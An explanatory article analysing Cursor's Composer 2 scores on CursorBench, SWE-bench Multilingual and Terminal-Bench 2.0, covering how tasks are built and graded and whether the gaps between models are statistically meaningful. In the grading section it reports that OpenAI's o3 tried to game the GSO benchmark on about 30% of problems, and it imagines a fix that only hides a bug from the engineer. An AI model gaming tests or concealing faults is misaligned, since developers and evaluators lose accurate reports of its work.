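# Composer 2's benchmark results: CursorBench, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.0

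## What Cursor released and the scores it reported

Composer 2 is a language model for programming that the software company Cursor released on 19 March 2026. Cursor reported three scores for it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's private test of coding agents. It scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark of issues already fixed in open-source projects in several programming languages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, it scored 61.7.

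Cursor's main product is a code editor of the same name, in which developers write and change software with help from language models. The company, incorporated as Anysphere, had more than a million daily users at the time of the release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). Developers can run models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the editor as well as Cursor's own, so Composer 2 competes with them there. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reported in August 2026 that SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of the company.

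### Coding agents, harnesses and effort settings

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by itself, reading and editing files and running commands over many steps. Suppose a developer types "the export button does nothing when the invoice list is empty". The model receives that sentence inside a much longer prompt. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's prompt also contains standing instructions, the format for calling tools, information about recent files and the developer's earlier messages. The model replies with an action, perhaps a search for the word "export". Software around the model runs the search and returns the matching lines as text. The model then opens one of the files, changes a condition, runs the project's tests, reads the failure message and makes another edit. When it stops, the developer can accept or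 reject the changed files. On harder tasks, Composer 2 can take hundreds of such actions.

The Cursor Research Team writes this loop as a formula in which x is the prompt, aₜ is the model's action at step t, and yₜ is the result of that action. The model samples each action from a probability distribution, π(aₜ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁). Sampling involves chance, so the same request can end in a working fix on one run and a broken one on the next. The formula shows that the model can learn about this codebase only through x and the y's, which other software produces.

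That other software, called the harness, gives a model its instructions and tools and runs its actions. Cursor's harness lets a model read and edit files, run shell commands, search the web, and search the codebase either by exact text or by meaning. Anthropic has its own harness, Claude Code. The choice of harness can determine whether a model completes a task. For example, a model looking for the code that cancels an upload may find a function named "abortTransfer" at once if it can search by meaning, but with only an exact-text search it has to guess the right word first. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, although people usually quote it as the model's alone.

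An effort setting, usually labeled low, medium, high or max, controls how much a model may reason before it answers. The same model can score quite differently at different settings, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the effort level. On Cursor's public leaderboard for a later version of CursorBench, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, scores 42.7% at low effort and costs an average of $1.43 per task. At max effort it scores 58.1% and costs $11.88, which is 15.4 points more for about eight times the money. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard's data, lists the effort level with each score for most models.

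### The model and its base

Composer 2 followed Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, and Cursor promoted its price as much as its quality. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor called the model "frontier-level at coding" and priced it at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A faster variant, which Cursor made the default, cost three times as much. In the post, Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run" but did not say whose model it had continued to pretrain.

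Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a local proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Kimi K2.5 is an open model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that not mentioning Kimi K2.5 had been a mistake. In a statement of 20 March, reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorized commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models. The technical report does name Kimi K2.5.

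Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at any one time. The Cursor Research Team chose it over two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, after comparing all three on internal tests. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on a set of factual questions about coding, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek V3.2 did better at reconstructing a file after many edits and at predicting the text of Cursor's own codebase. The team says it chose Kimi for its general strength and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure. It left coding-agent benchmarks out of the decision because it had found that agentic ability can change drastically during later training.

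Cursor then trained the model in two stages. The first, continued pretraining, resumed the base model's original training, which is predicting the next token of text, on a large collection of mostly code. Most of this stage used sequences of about 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with sequences of up to 256,000 and a brief round of training on targeted coding tasks. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task several times in a simulated Cursor session, and Cursor adjusted its weights according to the quality of the solutions. Smaller rewards and penalties covered coding style, communication and wasted effort. The training harness closely matched the one in Cursor's product, which Cursor also uses for CursorBench, so Composer 2 had been trained in conditions similar to the test's and other companies' models had not. VentureBeat reported Robinson's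 estimate that about a quarter of the total computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

### The results table

The launch post's table covered only Cursor's three Composer models. The technical report added seven from other companies: two Claude Opus models from Anthropic, three GPT models from OpenAI, GLM-5 from Zhipu AI, and Kimi K2.5 itself.

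These results date from March 2026. Cursor released a successor, Composer 2.5, on 18 May, according to handyai's *Model Drop*, and took down its Composer 2 documentation on 8 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Cursor's own leaderboard now uses different tasks. By December, its 53 entries did not include any Composer model, Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon led with 65.4%.

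| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5* / 75.1 | 76.8 / – |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 64.8* / 77.3 | 74.8 / – |
| Opus 4.6 High | 58.2 | 58.0 / 65.4 | 75.8 / 77.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5 | 60.5 / 62.2 | 68.3 / – |
| Opus 4.5 High | 48.4 | 52.1 / 59.8 | 73.8 / 76.2 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 65.9 |
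| GLM-5 | 42.7 | 59.6 / 56.2 | 66.9 / 73.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 56.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 | 65.1 / 73.0 |

*\* OpenAI's safety filters refused five tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor scored each refusal as zero.*

In the Opus 4.6 row, CursorBench has one score, 58.2, because the test is private and only Cursor can run it. SWE-bench Multilingual has two scores. Cursor measured 75.8 in its own harness, and 77.8 is the self-reported score, which the model's maker published, usually from a harness of its choice. A dash means that Cursor had no self-reported score to show. The Composer rows have single scores because Cursor is both the maker and the tester.

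The two Anthropic models are an exception on Terminal-Bench. The Cursor Research Team took their figures before the slash from the benchmark's official leaderboard, where the models ran in Claude Code rather than Cursor's harness. Composer 2 ranks third of the ten models on Terminal-Bench by the figures before the slash, but fifth if its 61.7 is compared with the self-reported figures after the slash.

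The table labels both Opus rows "High", so 58.2 is Opus 4.6's score at high effort. It gives no effort setting for GPT-5.4, also known as GPT-5.4 Thinking. SiliconANGLE described a chart that Cursor published at launch as showing Composer 2 behind GPT-5.4 at high and medium effort and ahead of it at low effort. GPT-5.4's score in the table is 63.9, above Composer 2's 61.3, so it cannot be the low-effort score. High effort is more likely than medium because the Opus rows use it, but the table doesn't rule out medium.

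One step in the effort setting can change a model's score by as much as the differences people quote between rival models. On a slightly later version of CursorBench, Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% at max effort and 61.6% at its default setting, according to handyai. That 3.2-point difference is about the size of Composer 2's lead over Opus 4.6, which the table lists only at high effort.

### The differences on CursorBench

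On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 17.1 points above Composer 1.5 and 25.3 above Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. It was much closer to the strongest models from other companies, scoring 3.1 points above Opus 4.6, 2.2 above GPT-5.3 Codex and 2.6 below GPT-5.4, which put it second in the table. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it came fifth by Cursor's own measurements, 0.1 points behind Opus 4.5.

The comparison with Kimi K2.5, Composer 2's base model, is the best single indication of what Cursor's training added, because both models ran in the same harness on the same tasks. Composer 2 scored 25.3 points higher on CursorBench, but this probably overstates the effect of the training somewhat, since part of the gain may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools rather than general programming skill. In the same harness, the gains were smaller on the two tests Cursor did not write, at 14.4 points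 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. That pattern is consistent with the tool-familiarity explanation but doesn't prove it.

Composer 2 scored higher than Composer 1.5 by 17.1 points on CursorBench, 7.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.8 on Terminal-Bench. The previous upgrade, from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, brought gains of 6.2, 9.0 and 7.9 points on the same benchmarks. The CursorBench gain was nearly three times as large as in the previous upgrade, while the SWE-bench Multilingual gain was slightly smaller.

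In the table, Composer 2's CursorBench score of 61.3 is about 39% higher than Composer 1.5's 44.2, but the Cursor Research Team reports a 37% relative improvement. Rush repeats the 37% figure in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the work. Rounding in the two scores cannot account for the difference. The percentage may be left over from an earlier run, since a Composer 1.5 score of about 44.7 would give 37%, but this is a guess. The error is small and understates Cursor's result.

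A bigger problem is that Cursor uses the percent sign for both relative gains and differences in points. The 37% gain it reports on CursorBench is relative, but its "7.8% improvement" over Composer 1.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual is a difference in points, from 65.9 to 73.7. Comparing the two figures makes the CursorBench gain look almost five times as large. It is about 2.2 times as large in points and a little over 3 times as large in relative terms (39% against 12%).

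## How a CursorBench score is produced

Composer 2's score of 61.3 is an average over many attempts at jobs that Cursor's engineers had given to a coding agent. For each job, Cursor keeps the engineer's request and the code the engineer eventually saved. It gives the request to the model it is testing, lets the model work on the same codebase, and has a second AI agent judge the result.

### From saved code to a test task

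Cursor finds these jobs with Cursor Blame, a feature of its editor. Programmers save changes to a project in batches called commits, and a standard command, git blame, shows which commit last changed each line of a file. According to Cursor's documentation, Cursor Blame also labels each line as written by a person, generated by an agent, or accepted from Tab, the editor's autocomplete. For agent-generated lines, it records the model and conversation that produced them.

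That record lets Cursor trace finished code back to the request behind it. The request becomes the test prompt, and the committed code becomes the reference solution, a known good answer to compare others with. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Cursor's March 2026 account of its method, Jain writes that many tasks come from the company's internal codebase and from "controlled sources", which he does not identify.

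The first version of the benchmark took more manual work. Cursor's *Composer*, the October 2025 announcement of Composer 1, described "hand-curated optimal solutions" to requests from the company's engineers and researchers. Rush, posting on the forum Hacker News as srush, said that engineers recorded real questions they were asking models and the code changes they ended up making, and that the team "cleaned these up". Jain doesn't say how much cleaning the newer tasks receive. They probably need some, because a request from the middle of a conversation can depend on earlier messages, and a commit can include unrelated changes.

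This way of collecting tasks affects how hard they are. If every agent failed and the engineer wrote the code by hand, Cursor Blame has no agent-generated line to trace, so the task is unlikely to enter the pool. The pool therefore favors work that some agent could already do. But the engineer could correct the agent along the way, whereas the model being tested seems to get only the opening request. Cursor can also choose harder tasks, and Jain writes that it has been adding more challenging ones.

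### A bug that is not in the file

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* includes two example tasks. The first, which is shortened and disguised, begins with an engineer's complaint about a program that makes up to three attempts at a scoring job. The second and third attempts had succeeded, but the program still reported that it had failed after three attempts because of a canceled request. The engineer points to 35 lines of one file, asks whether they contain a bug, and tells the agent to look at the production logs and fix the problem.

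The fault isn't in those lines. One of them contains the keyword `using`, a recent addition to JavaScript and its variant TypeScript that cleans up a resource automatically when the program leaves a block of code. Many JavaScript engines don't support the keyword, so a build tool, esbuild, translates it into older JavaScript before the program runs. Version 0.20.2 of esbuild made a mistake when it did this inside a loop. In simplified form, the loop that actually ran worked like this:

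```
for (let attempt = 1; attempt <= 3; attempt++) {
  try {
    try {
      runScoring();
    } catch (e) {
      var error = e, failed = true;  // shared by all attempts
    } finally {
      if (failed) throw error;       // still true next time
    }
  } catch (e) {
    lastError = e;                   // then try again
  }
}
```

On the first attempt, the canceled request sets `failed` to true, and the code correctly throws an error. But a JavaScript variable declared with `var` belongs to the whole function, not to a single pass through the loop, so `failed` is still true on the second attempt. The scoring succeeds this time, but the cleanup step checks `failed` and throws the old error again. The same thing happens on the third attempt.

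An agent can't see this by reading the file, because the faulty code exists only in the build tool's output. The logs also contain warnings from unrelated services that could be mistaken for the cause. So could `lastError`, a variable in the loop that keeps its value from one attempt to the next. The stale error would return immediately even if the agent made the sensible-looking fix of clearing `lastError` before each attempt.

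### Running the agent and grading its work

To run this task, Cursor sets up the codebase as it stood before the engineer's fix on Anyrun, its internal platform for running untrusted code. Each attempt gets a virtual machine that can hold a complete development setup, including a browser. The model then receives the prompt and works in Cursor's harness as it would for a customer. When the Cursor Research Team tests a model during training, it keeps the editor and its server software at fixed versions so that product updates can't change the scores.

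When the model stops, an AI agent called an agentic grader inspects the submitted solution and decides whether it completes the task. Most public coding benchmarks instead use automated tests, which run the changed code and compare its behavior with the expected behavior. Tests take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can reject a good solution that differs from the one the test writers had in mind. Jain gives this as a reason for using agentic graders, since a short, vague request usually has several acceptable answers.

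The retry loop bug can be fixed in at least three ways. A model could upgrade esbuild to a version without the bug, replace `using` with explicit cleanup code, or move the loop body into a separate function so that each attempt gets fresh variables. These repairs touch different files, and a test that checked for one of them would fail the other two. A better test would simulate a canceled request followed by a successful one and check that the program reports success. That test would still need to build the unrepaired code with the faulty version of esbuild, because the original program would also pass with a different build tool.

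An agentic grader could run such a simulation, read the model's changes and compare them with the engineer's commit. It would also have to decide, based on its instructions, whether a change that only hides the bug counts as a solution, which the simulation can't determine. For example, the model might leave the cause in place and add a line that ignores the final error whenever an attempt has produced a result, so that the engineer no longer sees the message.

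Cursor has not described how its grader works, but a related system shows one option. *Coding Evals* (Jain, 2025), a talk about benchmarks Jain had worked on, describes a check for GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make existing software run faster. GPT-5 read the agent's change, an expert's change and the tests, then judged whether the agent had gamed the benchmark instead of improving the software. The system did this several times and took the consensus. The GSO team needed this check because agents could pass the tests without improving the software. OpenAI's o3 model had tried to game the benchmark on about 30% of the problems. Tests can also miss plain errors. In another of Jain's examples, a task called for a sorted list, but the tests accepted an unsorted one.

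Jain acknowledges in his post on CursorBench that an agent's work can look correct to an AI grader and still feel worse to a developer. Cursor looks for such cases through online evaluation, which measures how an agent performs for real users. People at Cursor also review some of the runs. Nate Schmidt, who works on evaluations there, said in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* that his team read a newer model's reasoning on the hardest tasks because its score on a later version of the test seemed suspiciously high. It is unclear how often they do this when a score looks normal.

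### Counting broken responses in 954 files

The second example in the technical report needs a different kind of grading, because the answer is a number. Chat services usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. In the faulty responses, each piece repeated all the text so far and added a little more, so "Now I" was followed by "Now I need to updat". The engineer thinks this happens mostly in the model's reasoning, before the visible reply, and wants to know how common it is. The evidence is a folder of 954 response files.

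The agent has to turn the engineer's description into a rule that a program can apply. The Python reference solution takes the first line of each block of reasoning, provided it is between 2 and 50 characters long, and splits the text at each later line that starts with the same characters. It counts the response as faulty if at least three pieces in a row each repeat the whole previous piece and extend it.

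Much of the difficulty is setting the threshold. A program that accepted any two matching pieces could count normal writing in which one line happens to extend the line before it, while one that required a long chain would miss real cases. The files also contain a variant of the bug that the engineer doesn't mention, in which the text grows for only two lines before it starts repeating. A model that tests its program only on the example in the prompt may miss this variant.

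According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the agent must arrive at an exact count. A grader can check a count far more easily than it can judge a repair to the retry loop, but the result is reliable only if the reference count is correct. The reference code searches only the reasoning, whereas the engineer wrote that the bug happened "mostly" there. If some visible replies had the same fault, an agent that included them would answer the engineer's question better but could fail the task for doing so. The files may contain no such cases, but outsiders can't tell because Cursor has published neither the files nor the count.

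### From verdicts to a score

Because chance affects each run, Cursor goes through the whole set of tasks more than once and averages the results. With N tasks and R passes through the set, the score is

score = 100 × (sum of all verdicts) / (N × R)

where each verdict is 1 if the grader accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. With 200 tasks and three passes, for example, there would be 600 attempts, and 368 accepted solutions would give a score of 61.3. Those numbers are invented, since Cursor has published neither N nor R. It also hasn't said whether a solution can earn partial credit, although it calls the result "accuracy", which suggests a plain pass or fail.

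An average doesn't show how consistent a model is. A model that always solved the same 61% of the tasks and never solved the others would score the same as one with a 61% chance on every task. A developer who retried a failed task would often succeed with the second model but never with the first. During training, the Cursor Research Team tracked a related measure, how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. It rose along with the average, but the team published it only as a training curve for its own model, not as a comparison with others.

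Speed and cost don't enter the score. The team records them separately, along with the number of tokens each model generates.

### The size of the tasks

CursorBench tasks have much shorter prompts than those of public benchmarks, and much longer solutions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives these medians:

| | CursorBench | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed in the reference solution | 181 | 7–10 |
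| Characters in the prompt | 390 | 1,185–3,055 |

The 7-to-10-line range covers SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects. By these figures, a typical CursorBench solution changes at least 18 times as many lines, and its prompt is an eighth to a third as long. The two example prompts are also short, at about 250 and 440 characters as printed. Schmidt described an even shorter one from a later version, which consists of a crash report and the word "fix".

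Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, argues that the two kinds of benchmark therefore test different skills. A long description with a short solution tests whether a model can follow instructions, while a short description with a long solution tests whether it can work out what the developer wants. The argument has some merit, particularly as 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. But neither of Cursor's own examples fits this distinction very well. In the retry-loop task, the engineer supplies the error message, the file and the line numbers, and their goal is obvious. The hard part is diagnosing the problem, and the fix could be as small as a new version number for esbuild. In the streaming task, the request is also clear enough, and the work is in examining the data.

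The number of changed lines is a poor guide to difficulty, as Jain partly concedes when he calls it an imperfect measure. Renaming a function throughout a large codebase, for example, changes many lines but can be routine. Cognition, another company that makes coding agents, made its own benchmark harder through stricter quality criteria instead of larger changes. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that agents find FrontierCode's tasks harder than those in benchmarks with bigger solutions, such as DeepSWE. The line counts show that CursorBench includes larger pieces of work than the SWE-bench sets, but not how much harder that work is.

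When Composer 2 came out, SiliconANGLE reported that the average CursorBench challenge "includes 352 lines of code spread across eight files", nearly twice the 181 lines in the technical report. The 352 is probably a mean and the 181 a median, since a few very large tasks raise the mean but barely affect the median. SiliconANGLE doesn't say where its number came from, and its wording could also refer to the code an agent has to read. If 352 is a mean of changed lines, about half the tasks change 181 lines or fewer, and some change many more than 352. It also isn't directly comparable to the 7 to 10 lines given for the public benchmarks, which are medians.

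### What version 3 added and what the score leaves out

CursorBench-3, the version on which Composer 2 scored 61.3, has tasks about twice as large as the first version's, in both lines and files. Jain says Cursor also added harder kinds of work, such as tasks that involve monorepos (single repositories that hold many projects) and tasks that require an agent to investigate production logs or run long experiments. The tasks all still fit into a single session with the agent.

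Most of the tasks probably involve changing code, since Cursor's leaderboard page describes version 3.0 as focused on edits, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and bug fixes. The streaming task shows that the set also included other work, but Cursor didn't add problems devoted to planning, code review and understanding a codebase until version 3.1. The score of 61.3 is therefore weak evidence about how well Composer 2 plans a project or reviews someone else's code.

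CursorBench tasks have probably grown for two reasons. Heloir Yan attributes the growth to developers asking agents to do more, not to a decision by Cursor to make the test harder. Cursor does draw its tasks from real sessions, and its engineers may well be handing over bigger jobs. But Cursor also chooses which sessions become tasks, and Jain presents the harder ones as deliberate additions. Outsiders can't separate the two causes without knowing how Cursor chooses.

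The score of 61.3 is more safely read as a measure of correctness alone, so a clumsy patch that works may count as a success. In the March 2026 post, Jain says that the results he presents concern the correctness of solutions, and that Cursor also looks at quality, efficiency and interaction. When Cursor introduced the benchmark in 2025, it said that the scoring covered how well an agent followed the codebase's existing abstractions and good engineering practice, and *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) still describes CursorBench that way.

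Cursor covers some of the rest with five further evaluations:

- An intent evaluation looks at how a model handles ambiguous prompts.
- An instruction-following evaluation checks whether it obeys the system prompt, the user's prompt, and any rules and skills that apply.
- An "eager editing" evaluation gives it questions that it should answer without changing any code.
- A code quality evaluation judges both the code and the comments in it.
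- An interruption evaluation tests how it responds when a user breaks in with feedback while it is working.

For each evaluation, the team collects cases that bring out the behavior and writes a scoring guide. The evaluations cover things developers notice quickly, such as an agent rewriting a file when someone only asked how the file works. Cursor's technical report includes no results from these evaluations for Composer 2 or other models.

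### What Cursor has not published

The technical report, Jain's post, the launch announcement and, as of December 2026, Cursor's leaderboard page don't give the number of tasks in CursorBench. A reader asked for the number and a breakdown by domain in a 2025 reply to srush's description of the benchmark. Without the number, it's hard to know how many tasks a small lead represents. Composer 2's 3.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 would be a net difference of about three tasks in a set of 100, and 15 or 16 in a set of 500. A developer who writes mobile apps, for example, also can't tell whether the benchmark contains any similar work, because there is no breakdown by domain.

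Cursor hasn't published how many passes it ran on CursorBench or how much the scores varied between them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says only that Cursor averaged scores over "multiple passes". For Terminal-Bench, Cursor said in the launch post that it ran each combination of model and agent five times. A three-point gap on CursorBench would be more reliable if the passes differed by half a point than if they differed by four.

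Cursor also keeps the grader's instructions private and hasn't named the grading model. Readers therefore can't tell whether the grader runs the code or only reads it, how closely a solution has to match the reference, or whether hiding an error counts as fixing it. Cursor mentions better grading criteria for some of the editing tasks in its changelog for version 3.1, but doesn't say how many tasks this affected or whether scores rose or fell.

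The grader's error rate may be the most important gap. Jain says that agentic graders score the tasks "reliably" but gives no figure. Suppose that a model's true success rate is p, and that the grader rejects a share m of the correct solutions and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The model's reported success rate is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A grader that rejected 5% of correct solutions and accepted 20% of wrong ones would give a score of 61.3% to a model that solved 55.1% of the tasks. If it rejected 10% and accepted 5%, the same score would correspond to a true rate of 66.2%. If the error rates were the same for every model, the gaps between models would shrink, but their order would stay the same.

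The models' order could change if the grader made more mistakes with some models than with others. For example, it might favor solutions that resemble the reference, and an agent wrote at least part of many references. If that agent ran on a model in the results table, that model could have an advantage. There is no evidence that this happened. Cursor could check, because Cursor Blame records which model generated each line, but it hasn't published a breakdown of the references by model.

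Apart from the two examples, Cursor keeps the tasks private. It has a good reason to, since published tasks would get into other companies' training data. But this also means that nobody else can check them for unclear prompts or wrong reference solutions. Such problems can be common even in a well-known benchmark. In his case against public benchmarks, Jain cites OpenAI's finding that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems in SWE-bench Verified had flawed tests, which OpenAI could discover because the tasks were public.

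## Judging whether the gaps between models are real

Composer 2 scored 17.1 points above Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, 3.1 above Opus 4.6 and 2.6 below GPT-5.4. Luck affects all these gaps, and Cursor published no error bars to show by how much. Jain writes that CursorBench "distinguishes reliably" between models that developers experience as meaningfully different. Cursor now warns in a footnote to its leaderboard that small differences "may not be statistically meaningful", without saying what counts as small. Standard statistics can give a rough estimate of how large a gap luck could produce, even though Cursor hasn't disclosed the number of tasks.

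### Two sources of chance

A model's score would change if it attempted the same tasks again. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It tested three models in two harnesses at two settings each, and ran every combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

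In one example, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B received the same request to change Paginator, a component of the web framework Django, and began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", which led to different first commands. The first run looked inside a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Both runs used a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, but small numerical differences in the computation can still make runs diverge.

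The score would also have changed if Cursor had picked different tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always answered a given question the same way, replacing the questions with 100 others of the same kind would typically change a model's score by about five. A two-question lead is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

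How much the choice of tasks matters depends on which kind of accuracy a reader wants to know. A 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. A developer choosing a model needs generalized accuracy, because their own work isn't in CursorBench.

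Repeated passes reduce only the run-to-run part of the uncertainty. With N tasks and R passes, the variance of a score is

(variance between tasks + variance between runs / R) / N

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the variance between runs of the same task is 1/6. Compared with running each task once, two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The margin of error depends on the square root of the variance, so extra runs can shrink it by 42% at most, and reducing it further requires more tasks.

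*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks. The margin of error was 0.4 to 1.9 points either way from variation between runs, and 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks. Since Cursor also used "multiple passes", most of the remaining uncertainty in CursorBench scores probably comes from the choice of tasks too.

### How many tasks each gap needs

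If a model passes a share p of n tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of such tests, the true rate should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate. On 100 tasks, Composer 2's score of 61.3% would have a standard error of 4.9 points and a margin of about 9.5 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many tasks.

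A gap between two models includes the uncertainty of both scores. If the models' results are independent of each other, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁) / n + p₂(1 − p₂) / n)

Turning the formula round gives the n at which a gap equals exactly 1.96 standard errors:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For Composer 2, p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.613 × 0.387, or 0.2372. For Composer 1.5 the same product is 0.442 × 0.558, or 0.2466. They add up to 0.4839, and multiplying by 1.96² gives 1.859. The gap is 0.171, whose square is 0.02924, and 1.859 divided by 0.02924 is about 64. The other two calculations follow the same steps:

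| Composer 2 against | Sum of the two products | Gap squared | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | 0.4839 | 0.029241 | 64 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.4805 | 0.000961 | about 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.4679 | 0.000676 | about 2,700 |

The sums are almost the same, so the number of tasks needed depends mainly on the size of the gap. The lead over Opus 4.6 is about 5.5 times smaller than the lead over Composer 1.5, and showing that it is real takes 30 times as many tasks.

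With this many tasks, the gaps Cursor observed would just count as significant. A new test would need about twice as many to detect gaps of that size reliably. If Composer 2 really were 3.1 points better than Opus 4.6, a test with 1,900 tasks would detect the difference only about half the time, because chance would shrink the measured gap as often as it enlarged it. Miller's formula gives about 3,900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

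CursorBench is unlikely to be that large. Wang notes that leading agent benchmarks often have fewer than 1,000 questions, and CursorBench tasks are expensive to run and grade. If CursorBench is of ordinary size, this calculation supports the lead over Composer 1.5, but the other two gaps could be due to chance.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

The calculation so far is too strict because it assumes the two models were tested on different tasks. All the models attempted the same CursorBench tasks, and a hard task tends to be hard for all of them. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models' scores on each task, which cancels out the difficulty they share.

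Suppose two models attempt the same 500 tasks once each, and the first solves 307 and the second 291, a gap of 3.2 points. Treated as independent, the gap is only about one standard error, well short of 1.96. A paired test ignores the tasks that both models solved or both failed, and counts only those where they differ:

| | Both solved | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Gap in standard errors |
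|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less agreement | 250 | 57 | 41 | 152 | 1.6 |
| More agreement | 280 | 27 | 11 | 182 | 2.6 |

The last column is the difference between the two "only" counts divided by the square root of their sum. In the top row, 57 against 41 could easily be luck. In the bottom row, 27 against 11 probably isn't. Both rows have the same pair of scores, so telling which one applies requires task-by-task results, which only Cursor has.

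Readers who have only the averages can estimate the paired standard error of a gap from the ordinary standard error of one model's score, because Wang found the two to be close across many benchmarks. Using this estimate roughly halves the number of tasks needed, to about 31 for Composer 1.5, 950 for Opus 4.6 and 1,350 for GPT-5.4.

Averaging over several passes can lower these numbers further. For HumanEval, an older set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable gap between typical models falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging. The reduction is large because the same questions are mostly hard for models of similar ability, so the main source of noise in the paired difference is run-to-run variation, which averaging reduces.

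Pairing scores by task helps less when models have different strengths. Vrdoljak and colleagues found Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the paired 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +9.7. The two models' scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42. On those figures, detecting a 3.6-point gap would take about 240 tasks with pairing and about 400 without it.

However, a benchmark can sometimes separate close models without thousands of tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports paired tests on about 160 accounting tasks. Gaps of 1.2 and 1.9 points between neighboring models were not significant, but gaps of 3.7 and 3.8 points narrowly were, even after correction for 36 comparisons. Composer 2's 3.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 would be borderline on a test like that.

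Even paired tests can leave much of the order of a long leaderboard undecided. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) cites an analysis of the top thirty SWE-bench Verified entries that found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighboring pairs. This isn't very surprising, since the thirty scores span only 8.8 points, with an average step of 0.3, but it's a good reason not to read much into a difference of one place in a ranking.

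Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation, based on an example that assumes an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap and no run-to-run variation. The example contains an arithmetic slip. With the correlation Miller assumes, pairing cuts the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, not to 1/9, so the example requires about 730 questions instead of 969. Run-to-run variation would increase that number.

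Cursor could publish paired intervals for its results table using existing methods and without revealing any tasks. The statistical routines in *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, are all decades old.

### What partial credit, related tasks and the grader would change

The formula p(1 − p) assumes that each attempt either passes or fails. If CursorBench awards partial credit, scores vary less and fewer tasks are needed. For example, a model that scored exactly 0.6 on every task would average 60% with no variance between tasks, whereas one that passed 60% of tasks and failed the rest would have the largest variance possible for that average.

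Partial credit can narrow the margin of error considerably. On the 100 tasks of ExpertCrowd-SWE, which does give partial credit, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% with a margin of 4.7 points. The same score from one pass-or-fail attempt at each task would have a margin of 9.2 points. Running each task five times explains only part of the difference.

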